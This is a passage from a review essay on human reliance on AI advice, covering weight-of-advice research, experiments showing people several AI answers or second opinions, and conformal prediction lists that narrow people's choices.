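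The mean weight of advice is also a poor guide to accuracy. If a judge and an adviser are equally accurate and err independently, a judge who always moves 39% of the way toward the advice cuts the error variance by 48%, almost as much as the 50% from averaging the two estimates equally. A judge who adopts the advice outright in 39% of cases and ignores it in the rest, with no idea which estimate is better, does not reduce the error variance at all. Both judges have a mean weight of advice of 0.39, so choosing between the estimates wastes much more of the advice than discounting it does.

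Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, used students' guesses at the calories in various foods to calculate how much averaging could reduce error. A single guess was wrong by 91 calories on average, the mean of two guesses by 74, and the mean of six by 55.

Picking one candidate gives up this cancelling of errors. If an AI system offers four estimates of what a building project will cost, a user who picks one keeps the whole of its error, while the average of the four might be closer than any of them. How much closer depends on how much error the estimates share. If c is the correlation between their errors, averaging n equally accurate estimates multiplies the error variance by

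c + (1 − c) / n

Averaging four estimates with independent errors cuts the variance to a quarter of a single estimate's, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, 85% of the variance remains. Repeated answers from one model are probably closer to the second case, since they often fail on the same problems.

Averaging makes no sense for many requests. If one path goes around a lake to the left and another goes to the right, their average goes through the water. Four versions of a function can't be sensibly averaged either. When the answers are categories, such as diagnoses, the nearest equivalent of averaging is to take the most common one. For text, it is to combine the best parts of several candidates, but people can't do that in an interface that only lets them pick one.

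### When the adviser is an AI

Two early findings about machine advisers seem to conflict. Love and colleagues describe a forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) in which participants could use either their own forecast or an algorithm's. People who saw the algorithm make a mistake lost more trust in it than others lost in a human who made the same mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. Both findings can be true, since aversion appeared in people who had just watched the algorithm fail.

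*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reviews earlier work and reports that the weight given to advice in most of Logg and colleagues' experiments was still below one half, between 0.35 and 0.45. Among the national security professionals they recruited, it fell to between 0.15 and 0.30, even on subjects outside the professionals' expertise.

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave participants identical advice but told some that it came from people and others that it came from an AI. They recruited more than 1,100 people online and asked them questions with two possible answers, such as which city a photograph showed or whether a comment was sarcastic. Participants marked their answer and how sure they were on a slider, saw the advice, and could then move the slider again.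 They moved it more often after "AI" advice on paintings, cities and incomes, and more often after "human" advice on sarcasm, in line with their beliefs about who would be better at each task. When they did move it, they moved it about as far for either source.

On the paintings, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points when the advice was labelled as AI and by 7.1 when the same advice was labelled as human. But a label can only help people choose between sources. When one AI system produces all the candidates, they all carry the same label, so any trust or distrust it inspires applies equally to the good and the bad ones.

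Professionals given a well-tested algorithm have relied on it more heavily. Pálfi and colleagues asked 157 family doctors in the UK to estimate the risk of bowel cancer in 20 hypothetical patients, before and after seeing the figure from QCancer, an established risk calculator. The average weight of advice was 0.54, among the highest in the literature. Only 12% of the final estimates fell near the middle of the two figures, however. In 29% of answers the doctors kept their own estimate, and in 27% they adopted the calculator's exactly. Telling half the doctors how the calculator worked and how accurate it was made no detectable difference. Because the patients were hypothetical, the study could not test whether the doctors were right to follow the calculator as closely as they did.

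People do compromise in some settings. In a long series of trials run by Love and colleagues, 89 participants judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display, saw a machine's estimate, responded again and then learned the true answer. Most participants were best described as moving a constant share of the distance to the machine's estimate, however far away it was. Frequent feedback and a simple visual scale may encourage this, but requests to a language model typically involve neither.

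More recent work has added a second AI. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants in a university course played a city manager who makes forecasts, such as how many applications a grant programme will receive. After a first forecast, they saw advice from an "enterprise AI" belonging to the city, a "personal AI" like ChatGPT, a human expert, or both AIs together. No AI system was involved. The researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance, so the experiment measured reactions to how the advisers were described, not to the quality of current models.

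With both AIs on screen, the final forecast was best described as a mixture with a weight of 0.35 on the participant's own first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. These weights are close to equal thirds, so participants hardly favoured their own forecasts. When the enterprise AI was the only adviser, the same method gave it a weight of 0.65 and the participant 0.35. Adding the second AI thus seems to have reduced the first AI's weight but not the participant's. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (Yaniv and Milyavsky, 2007) studied groups of two, four and eight human advisers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel report a similar pattern from that study, with the advisers' combined weight barely depending on how many there were. The comparison between one AI and two is only suggestive, because everyone met the tasks in the same order and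 the single-adviser weight could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.79.

The measured weight people give to advice depends heavily on how it is calculated. Liu and Sinchaisri fitted one weight to all participants' rounds together, which gives the rounds with the biggest disagreements the most influence. Suppose somebody ignores advice that is 10 units away and moves 60 units towards advice that is 100 units away. The average of the two weights is 0.30, but the fitted weight is 0.59. For single advisers, the fitted weights were 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. Averaging each person's weights, as most earlier studies did, gave 0.38 for the enterprise AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. Because the enterprise AI ranks highest under the first method and the human expert under the second, the experiment supports neither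 algorithm aversion nor algorithm appreciation. The averaged weights are also very close to the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across the older literature.

One part of the experiment directly shows the value of cancelling errors. In some rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri set the two AIs' forecasts at equal distances on either side of the true value, so averaging them would have given exactly the right answer. The participants weren't told this, and their final forecasts were still off by 24.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Much of the remaining error probably came from their own first forecasts. Suppose a participant's first forecast is 60 too high, the enterprise AI's is 50 too low and the personal AI's is 50 too high. The weights of 0.35, 0.37 and 0.28 then produce a forecast that is 16.5 too high. That is worse than averaging the two AIs but much better than picking either one,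 which would leave the forecast off by 50.

Participants also passed up advice that took a little effort to get. In other rounds they had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's forecast. They saw the forecast in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten, partly because more of them ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 never saw it in the ten rounds that required a code. Reading four long candidates takes far more effort than typing ten characters, so some people offered several candidates may well look at only one.

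### Picking without a first estimate

In the experiments that found algorithm aversion, people could always use their own forecast instead of the algorithm's. People who have no answer of their own may defer to the AI instead of discounting its advice.

The best evidence on how people weigh advice comes from Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel. In their first study, one group of students guessed the calories in a food, saw five other people's guesses and gave a final answer. A second group saw six guesses about a food identified only by a letter, so they could form no opinion of their own. The first group kept their original guess in 52.5% of cases, and their final answers were off by 76 calories on average. The second group weighed the guesses more evenly and were off by 66. Soll and Mannes likewise found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining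 other people's estimates.

People can become attached to an answer without writing it down. In the second study, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked neither group for a first guess, yet the students who knew the food's name still did worse. Their guesses were off by 76 calories, compared with 66 for the students who didn't know it. Knowing the question was enough for them to form a view and favour the guesses near it. Yaniv and Milyavsky found that judges heavily discounted opinions far from their own. A programmer who has never thought about empty lists may therefore prefer the averaging function that doesn't check for them, because it is closest to the one they had in mind.

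So people who know the subject will probably favour candidates that match their expectations, while people who don't will depend entirely on what the AI offers. In the opening example, a judge starts at 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 115. Without a first estimate, the same person might choose among four AI answers that are all close to 140. If the truth is 140, the judge who discounts the advice is off by 25 and the chooser is almost right. If the truth is 100, the judge is off by 15 and the chooser by about 40. Discounting makes the final estimate less accurate when the advice is good, but it limits the error when the AI's answers all share a flaw.

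The calorie experiments complicate the case for making reviewers answer first, because they suggest that people make better use of others' opinions if they hold back their own. But the advisers were fellow students who erred independently, so the participant's own guess deserved no more weight than any of the other five. An overseer's judgement matters most when the AI's answers are all wrong in the same way, and none of the calorie experiments tested that. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel themselves say that holding back is less useful to a person who knows more than the advisers.

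Choosing an option can also make people attached to it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt in which people who had first chosen one of three options made poorer use of what other group members told them. In an experiment by Trouche and colleagues, participants favoured an answer simply because they believed it was theirs. A person who picks an AI output may likewise start to treat it as their own and defend it against later evidence of a flaw, although neither experiment involved choosing among AI outputs.

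Most of these experiments asked for numerical estimates, and Bailey and colleagues explicitly excluded choices between qualitatively different options. Experiments with panels of three and five AI advisers come closer to choosing among outputs. Even for numerical estimates, the weight of advice measures how far people move towards the advice, not how well they tell good advice from bad. Suppose half of an AI's answers are right. One person moves halfway towards every answer, while another adopts all the right ones and ignores all the wrong ones. Both have an average weight of 0.5, but only the second exercises any oversight.

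To measure that ability, an experiment has to compare the weights people give to good and bad advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger did this in a study described by Pálfi and colleagues. They randomly paired participants with a good or a poor adviser on general knowledge questions and gave them the right answers as they went along. Participants gave the good adviser's advice a weight of 0.52 and the poor adviser's a weight of 0.26. They could tell good advice from poor, but those with the poor adviser still moved about a quarter of the way towards advice that their own experience had shown to be poor. A person choosing among AI outputs seldom gets the right answer after each choice, and so has less chance to learn to discount poor advice even this much.

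## Experiments in which people see several AI answers at once

People who choose among AI outputs seldom find out which one was right, but they can compare the outputs with each other. If a model gives conflicting answers to the same factual question, at least one is wrong, whereas matching answers may all be right or may share a flaw. In several experiments, researchers showed people more than one AI answer at a time and recorded how they responded to disagreement and agreement.

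### One passage, two or three

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people online which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants answered, read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, and then took a three-question comprehension test. Correct passages named the United Kingdom and incorrect ones named Germany. The researchers generated the passages with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and edited them so that both versions gave parallel details. They tested 14 arrangements of correct and incorrect passages, with 18 people in each.

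When all the passages agreed, people followed them about 95% of the time, whether the passages were right or wrong. Of the 19 participants who started with the right answer and then saw only wrong passages, 18 switched to Germany. Three of the 19 saw just one passage, and of the 16 who saw two or three, 15 switched. Of the 38 who started with a wrong answer and then saw only right passages, 36 switched.

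When three passages split two against one, fewer people followed the majority. Of the 16 people who started with the right answer and saw a wrong majority, 11 (69%) switched to it. Of the 38 who started with a wrong answer and saw a right majority, 27 (71%) switched. Disagreement made people about equally reluctant to follow the majority whether it was right or wrong, but with groups this small, a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

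A single passage persuaded 14 of the 15 people it contradicted, which made it nearly as persuasive as several passages that agreed with each other. Because agreement could add so little, the experiment mostly measures how much less persuasive passages are when they disagree.

Conflicting passages also lowered people's opinion of the AI's abilities. Average comprehension scores hardly differed between people who saw consistent passages and people who saw conflicting ones. But after adjusting for factors such as how many passages were right and whether a right one came first, Lee and colleagues found that conflicting passages improved comprehension for people who saw two, with no clear effect for people who saw three. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". Another, who saw three passages, was confident in the answer "Germany" because it had come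 up twice. With two conflicting passages, there is no majority to follow, which may be why pairs did more to make people read carefully. The researchers suggest that three passages were also more tiring to read.

The experiment used one question and a model that is now old. The test asked for the passages' main answer, so some people who wrote "Germany" may have been reporting what they had read, not what they believed. Participants could not look anything up, so those who noticed a conflict could only reread the passages, and some of them chose the one that seemed more fluent or that matched what they already thought.

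### Panels of three and five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a larger test with 348 people and AI advisers whose accuracy they controlled. Each participant judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether a person in old US census data earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered, read predictions and reasons from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple statistical model, and was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. A language model only put the tree's reasons into prose, so the results depend less on the abilities of one generation of chatbots.

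Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time. On the income task, their final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from about 64% to 68%. On the reoffending task, the number of advisers made no significant difference, and on no task were five advisers significantly better than one. If the advisers had erred independently, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. But the advisers were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped, making the fourth and fifth less useful.

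The level of agreement within a panel had a much larger effect on behaviour. When a person's first answer on the income task was correct and the majority of three advisers was wrong, the person kept the correct answer 21% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 60% if one adviser dissented. However, dissent also made people less likely to accept good corrections. The table shows how often people switched from their first answer to the majority's.

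| Task (three advisers) | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Two to one, majority right | Two to one, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

On two of the tasks, people gave way to a unanimous panel slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The percentages are averages over participants, some of whom saw few cases of each kind, so these small gaps mean little. In every row, people gave way much less often to divided panels than to unanimous ones. In signal detection terms, dissent changed people's general readiness to object far more than their ability to tell a right majority from a wrong one.

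People can still become more accurate by following unanimous panels and resisting divided ones, because unanimous panels are right more often. They can do this without judging the merits of any case. After three AIs gave divided advice, people were more accurate on all three tasks. After unanimous advice, they improved on the reoffending and dating tasks but not on the income task, where they had already done well. Their confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after divided advice, even though the divided advice had also made them more accurate.

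In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three advisers names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. This did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed the majority.

These tasks were in one respect easier than choosing among drafts, because each question had only two possible answers. When the advisers disagreed, one side had to be right, and anyone who distrusted a unanimous panel knew the alternative. By contrast, four conflicting research summaries may all be wrong, and a reader who rejects them has to find the right account elsewhere.

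### A second opinion on every case

In most of these experiments, people answer first and see the AI's answers afterwards. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, instead showed the advice straight away, as a tool that offers several candidates does. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with a recommendation from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw a second opinion from a person who had judged the same reviews earlier.

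In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. Where the second opinion usually agreed with the AI, people followed wrong recommendations about 12 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about 6 points more often. That looks like a good exchange until one counts the cases. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the reviews and right on three quarters, so the estimated net effect on accuracy is

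0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6 = −1.5 percentage points

If both effects stayed the same, second opinions would raise accuracy only for an AI that was right less than two thirds of the time. A dissenting second opinion leads people away from a correct answer more often as the AI gets better. Reducing overreliance may still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

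The second opinions that reduced overreliance most were also the least accurate. Lu and colleagues grouped the people who supplied the opinions by how often they agreed with the AI. The reported agreement rates imply that the group that agreed most often was right on about 72% of the reviews, and the group that agreed least often on about 42%, which is worse than chance. Participants seem to have reacted to the disagreement itself rather than to the quality of the objection.

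In a second experiment, some of the 516 participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI. The label made no clear difference. In two of the four groups that received second opinions, people were significantly less accurate than those who had only the AI's recommendation.

In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. A little over a third of those who had this option ever used it. Among people who asked at least once and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people without the option. Underreliance did not rise significantly. This is the most encouraging result of the three experiments, but it is based on only 31 people, who chose to ask. The researchers matched them with others on traits such as age and education, but the people who asked may still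 have been more careful to begin with. When the second opinions usually disagreed with the AI, underreliance rose even among people who had asked for them.

### Why agreement persuades

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, GPT-4's answers to a question in three forms: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted. Each person saw all three, in varying order. Questionnaires on trust and workload showed no significant differences, which is unsurprising with so few people. In interviews, one participant said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google," and another took the repetition as a sign that the model was drawing on a reliable source, though both knew that the ten answers came from one model.

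How much should matching answers count? Suppose that a model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If it erred independently each time somebody repeated a question, three matching answers would be right with probability

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

If a model that is right 70% of the time always repeated its first answer, three matching answers would still be right only 70% of the time. For real samples from a single model, the figure falls between 70% and what it would be if the answers were independent, and it is often nearer 70%. People can't tell from the answers alone which case applies.

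One question in the study was a riddle about three unrelated girls. Olive has a sister, while Keira and Clarissa have brothers. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. Which girl has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but in one set of ten GPT-4 answers, eight named Keira first. A person who went with the majority would choose Keira, though checking that answer against the riddle would quickly rule it out, because the oldest child can't have an elder brother. Today's leading models are unlikely to fail this riddle. When they agree on a wrong answer, the problem is likely to be harder for the reader to check.

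Some participants treated the variation as a warning. One concluded from the conflicting answers that the model had no idea what it was talking about. But another, who had asked about the invention of the light bulb, thought differing answers showed how much the model knew, so people don't always read disagreement as a sign of error.

Contradictions within a single answer can also make people more cautious. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with an AI's help. They followed the AI's wrong answers less often when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or absent.

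The evidence that disagreement makes people cautious is stronger than the evidence that agreement convinces them. In the film-review experiments, a second opinion that agreed with the AI did not make people more likely to follow it. When the AI was wrong, people relied on it less with an agreeing second opinion than with none. Participants could judge the review for themselves, so the second opinion may have mattered less. Few people can check a claim about Nobel laureates from memory, and unanimous passages about such claims convinced almost everyone.

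Agreement among AI agents can also influence people through social pressure. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed social issues with one, three or five AI agents that all took the same view. Three agents that disagreed with participants shifted their opinions half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while one agent produced no such shift. Five agents shifted opinions no more than three did. Participants did not find the arguments more convincing when more agents made them, but they felt more pressure to agree. One of 31 people reported this pressure with a single agent, compared with six of 30 with five.

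Tsuchiya and Baba argue that people are more likely to treat agreement as evidence when a question has a correct answer. Some of their participants said the majority seemed more likely to be right, but the statistical support is thin. People who rated the AI as more intelligent followed it significantly more often in only two of nine groups. Both kinds of influence probably operate, and either could lead a person to accept a flaw that the answers share.

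### Too many answers or too even a split

Choice overload is the idea that people choose worse, or feel worse about choosing, as the number of options grows. *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) reports an experiment, unrelated to AI outputs, in which people felt more overloaded and confused as the number of options rose from 4 to 24. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an experiment in which AI support left people different numbers of actions to choose from, accuracy did not differ significantly between two, four and six actions, though people found the task more demanding with four or six than with one.

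Five advisers were no more helpful than three, but the benefit of having five depended on how their votes split. Participants were more accurate than before the advice on all three tasks after four-to-one splits, but on none of them after three-to-two splits. They had five explanations to read in both cases, so overload from the extra reading can't account for the difference.

A three-to-two split can be as good evidence as a two-to-one split. If advisers are equally accurate and err independently, only the size of the majority's lead matters, and a one-vote lead makes the majority right 70% of the time in both cases. Yet people gained from two-to-one advice but not from three-to-two advice. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, and participants' confidence did fall after three-to-two splits on two of the tasks. The cases that divided five trees almost evenly may also have been harder,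 making the majority less reliable than this calculation assumes.

On the income task, people mostly kept their own first answers when the panel split three to two. They switched to the majority's answer 31% of the time when it was right and 32% of the time when it was wrong. Someone choosing among four drafts may have no first answer to keep, so if the drafts split evenly, they could end up choosing by length, style or position.

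Advice to interface designers often aims to reduce this burden. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends offering few options, pointing out the differences between similar ones, and listing the most likely one first. It also allows the app to preselect that option where appropriate, so that people don't have to read the rest. Preselection suits someone picking a restaurant, but it undermines a choice meant as a check on the AI.

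### Highlighting the differences

Software can make outputs easier to compare. Gero and colleagues built an interface to do this. One view places outputs in a grid and gives the same colour to sentences that share wording and appear at a similar point in each output. Another view lists matching sentences together and greys out the words they repeat.

The researchers tested the interface on 24 graduate students. In one task, the students chose one of nine AI-written emails and edited it. They were no faster with the new interface than with a plain list, and no more willing to send the result. Some liked seeing all nine emails at once, while others found it overwhelming. In a harder task, they compared 25 answers from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4 and listed as many differences between the models as they could. They found significantly more with the new interface, but they also worked longer (9.7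 minutes on average instead of 8.8), so part of the gain may have come from the extra time. Any difference counted, whether or not it was an error.

Large sets of outputs can expose rare failures. One person who tried the interface on her own work, a tool for giving feedback to journalists, looked at 50 outputs and saw that her prompt had failed once. If the true failure rate was 2%, a set of four outputs would have contained a failure only about 8% of the time. Seeing rare failures helps someone deciding whether to trust a prompt or a model, but someone who needs only one good answer would have to read a lot of text to avoid an uncommon mistake.

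Highlighting also changes what people read. One student said she didn't finish reading a sentence when the colours marked it as similar to one she had already seen. That saves time, but two nearly identical sentences can differ by a single "not". If the same flaw appeared in every output, the sentences containing it would all be the same colour, and a reader who skips familiar colours would pay them the least attention.

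## Experiments in which an AI narrows the options

An AI can also narrow people's options by removing unlikely answers before they choose. This is easiest in classification, where the answer is one of a fixed set of labels, such as plant species or diseases. A shorter list leaves people fewer labels to compare but is more likely to omit the right one. Most experiments handle this trade-off with prediction sets, which are lists built to contain the right answer with a stated probability.

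### How conformal prediction builds a list

The usual way to build such a list is conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common version, which starts with a classifier that gives every label a probability. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so the method checks them against labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on.

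Suppose a botanist has nine such photographs and wants lists that include the right species at least 80% of the time. For each photograph, the botanist takes the probability that the classifier gave the right species and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the classifier thought the right species unlikely. In order, the nine scores are

0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55, 0.80, 0.93

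The threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × 0.8, rounded up, where n is the number of examples. Here that is position 8, so the threshold is 0.80. For a new photograph, the botanist lists every species that scores 0.80 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 0.20. If the classifier gives one species a probability of 0.90, the list has one entry. If it gives four species 0.45, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.04, the list has three.

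The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its right species is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. In eight of those ten ranks, the score doesn't exceed the threshold, so the list includes the right species with probability 0.8, which is the list's coverage. The argument holds even for a bad classifier, though a bad classifier produces longer lists.

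The 80% is an average over many photographs, so it isn't the chance that any particular list is right. Coverage could be 100% for the easiest 60% of photographs and 50% for the rest. The 80% is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples. If the botanist sets the threshold using only nine examples, long-run coverage will typically be about 12 percentage points above or below 80%. With 999 examples, the typical gap is about one point.

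Lists can be much less reliable than average when the right answer is rare. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* that standard lists may systematically omit rare species. If a species makes up one photograph in a thousand, leaving it out every time lowers coverage, the share of lists that contain the right answer, by only 0.1 percentage points. A separate guarantee for each species would fix this, but when many species have few examples, the lists become too long to use.

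The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. If the botanist moves to another region, the nine old photographs no longer represent the new ones, but the software may still show "80%" beside every list.

Coverage also does not measure how serious the mistakes are. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) compares methods on modelled clinical decisions about COVID-19. Nine methods had similar coverage, from 94% to 96%, but they led to severe errors in 0.56% to 5.10% of cases. The method with the fewest severe errors also had the highest overall loss.

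### Fixed lists and varying lists

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or said what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. The photographs and names had 20 possible labels, and the comments had 10. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the AI's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal list whose length varied. The two kinds of list included the correct label nearly equally often, and participants knew how often. The lists didn't show probabilities, and people could choose a label that wasn't listed.

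People were most accurate with conformal lists on all three tasks. On the comments, people who saw conformal lists were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who saw fixed lists. The reported effect sizes suggest that people without help scored just under 50%. Each effect in the table is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation among participants.

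| | Photographs | Comments | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first choice correct | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Average length of conformal list | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Accuracy gain, fixed list over no help | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy gain, conformal list over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy gain, conformal list over fixed list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Fastest group on average | Conformal list | No help | Conformal list |
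| Time difference, conformal list and no help | 0.4 (not significant) | 0.2 (not significant) | 0.9 |

The lists reliably saved time only on the names, where people with conformal lists were also significantly faster than people with fixed ones. Reading a list takes time, which may cancel out the time it saves.

Much of the gain in accuracy came from lists with a single label. When Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the lists for the comments to an average of 2.77 labels, with the same target coverage, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on lists of the same length, but fewer lists had just one label. A person who sees one label is deciding whether to accept a recommendation, so part of the gain came from good advice rather than selection. A more accurate classifier also produces more single-label lists, so people have less to choose between as AI improves.

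On the comments, the AI's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more often than people with conformal lists. The AI alone also did better on the names, but on the photographs even people without help beat it. Missing labels explain little of the shortfall on the comments. The lists omitted the right emotion about 8 times in 100, but people made about 41 errors in 100, so they made at least 33 of those errors when the right emotion was listed, and pick accuracy was at most 0.64.

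The advantage over fixed lists may depend on what the fixed lists show. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found that on easy images, conformal lists did no better, and sometimes worse, than fixed lists or the AI's top answer. Conformal lists helped most with images unlike the AI's training data, especially when the lists were short. According to *Conformal prediction and people* (2024), a blog post about the experiment, the fixed lists had ten labels with a probability beside each. Someone who sees 0.95 beside the first label and 0.01 beside the second can already tell that the AI is confident, so the length of a conformal list adds less information.

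### When people may choose only from the list

Participants in both of these experiments could ignore the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested one version of a system that accepted only the listed categories and another that added an "Other" option for choosing a different one. Its 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers, sorting 1,200 distorted images into 16 categories such as bear, oven and truck. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, while the classifier, VGG-19, which is now long out of date, was right 84.8% of the time.

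At every competitive coverage level, people who had to choose from the list were more accurate than people who could leave it by choosing "Other". Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people with the "Other" option sometimes identified the right category when the list omitted it, but more often chose wrongly when the list contained it. They apparently couldn't tell well enough when to leave the list.

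Under a forced choice, the success rate is exactly coverage times pick accuracy, so a designer can look for the list length that maximises the product. For example, if short lists had coverage of 0.94 and people picked correctly 90% of the time when the right answer was listed, the success rate would be 0.85. Longer lists with coverage of 0.99 and pick accuracy of 0.82 would give only 0.81. In the image experiment, when the list contained the right answer, people picked more accurately from shorter lists, except on easy images.

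This result is awkward for oversight because the more accurate system was the one that nobody could overrule. Such a system does better on average accuracy as long as its lists rarely omit the right answer. But an overseer's power to disregard the AI matters most when the right answer is missing from the list.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a series of decisions. In the experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game in which fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles and the player puts out one burning tile at each step. An AI trained on the game scored the burning tiles, and the player could choose only among those with scores close to the highest. The lists of allowed tiles came straight from these scores, so they had no stated probability of including the best tile.

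The researchers tried dozens of settings for how close a score had to be. At the best setting, the players' average reward (roughly minus the number of tiles that caught fire) was 29.65% higher than when they could choose any burning tile, and 2.31% higher than the AI's. So for every 10 tiles that unrestricted players lost, the AI lost about 7.2 and the restricted players about 7.0.

The AI therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain. The 2.31% may also be slightly too high because it is the best of dozens of noisy results (the optimizer's curse). Still, the players improved on an AI that was much better than they were, without having any information that it lacked.

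### When the right answer is missing

A person who must choose from a list will be wrong whenever it omits the right answer. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count a case as harm if a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. Suppose someone working alone would label 76 of 100 images correctly. The lists omit the right label for six images, three of which the person would have got right. If the lists also help the person correctly label 11 other images they would have got wrong, the total rises to 84. Despite the net gain of eight, the system caused three errors, which in a medical setting could mean three patients made worse off.

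The researchers used data on the same kind of distorted images and found that every setting that could exclude labels caused some harm. They could keep harm below a chosen limit, but this usually lowered accuracy. A limit of 1% of cases ruled out the most accurate settings.

These estimates assume that anyone who picks the right label from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that contains it. This is plausible, but nobody can test it directly, because it compares what a person chose from one list with what the same person would have chosen from the other. Under a weaker assumption that experiments can test, the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits on harm, which were often far apart. The researchers also counted all errors as equally bad, although some medical errors are worse than others.

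A list can make people's choices worse even when they are free to ignore it. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, the AI was poor at recognising some objects, such as bandages and batteries, and people with conformal lists tended to do worse on those objects than people without help. A botanist who knows a rare species well may lose the benefit of that knowledge if the lists always omit the species. The harm is therefore likely to be concentrated where the AI is weak, which is also where an overseer's own knowledge is most useful.

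### What a person can do with a list

Even when a list contains the right answer, it doesn't show which entries are more credible. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways of using such a list. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, some participants decided on a label first and then checked whether it was on the list, while others read the list first to learn what to look for.

These approaches can lead to different decisions. In an example adapted from Hullman and colleagues, a doctor gives diagnoses A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, then sees a 95% list containing only B and C. The doctor might divide 95% between B and C in their original proportions, which gives B 63%, C 32% and A 5%. If the doctor instead treats everything on the list as equally likely, B and C get 50% each. A cautious doctor might ignore the probabilities and choose the treatment whose worst outcome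 is least bad, which could mean treating for C if C is dangerous.

Hullman and colleagues conclude that the cautious approach is well justified in theory for people who want to limit the worst case. They find no single best procedure for people who want the best average result. The doctor who divides up the 95% also makes a mistake, because that figure is an average over all lists.

The usefulness of a list also depends on what the person knows. If people have no information that the AI lacks, Hullman and colleagues expect the best decisions to come from the AI alone, at least on the kinds of cases it has trained on. The wildfire players were a small exception. If a doctor knows something the AI doesn't, perhaps from talking to the patient, the probabilities used to make the list don't account for it. The extra information may point to a diagnosis that isn't listed, and a rule against choosing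 outside the list would prevent the doctor from acting on that information.

### Why labels are an easy case

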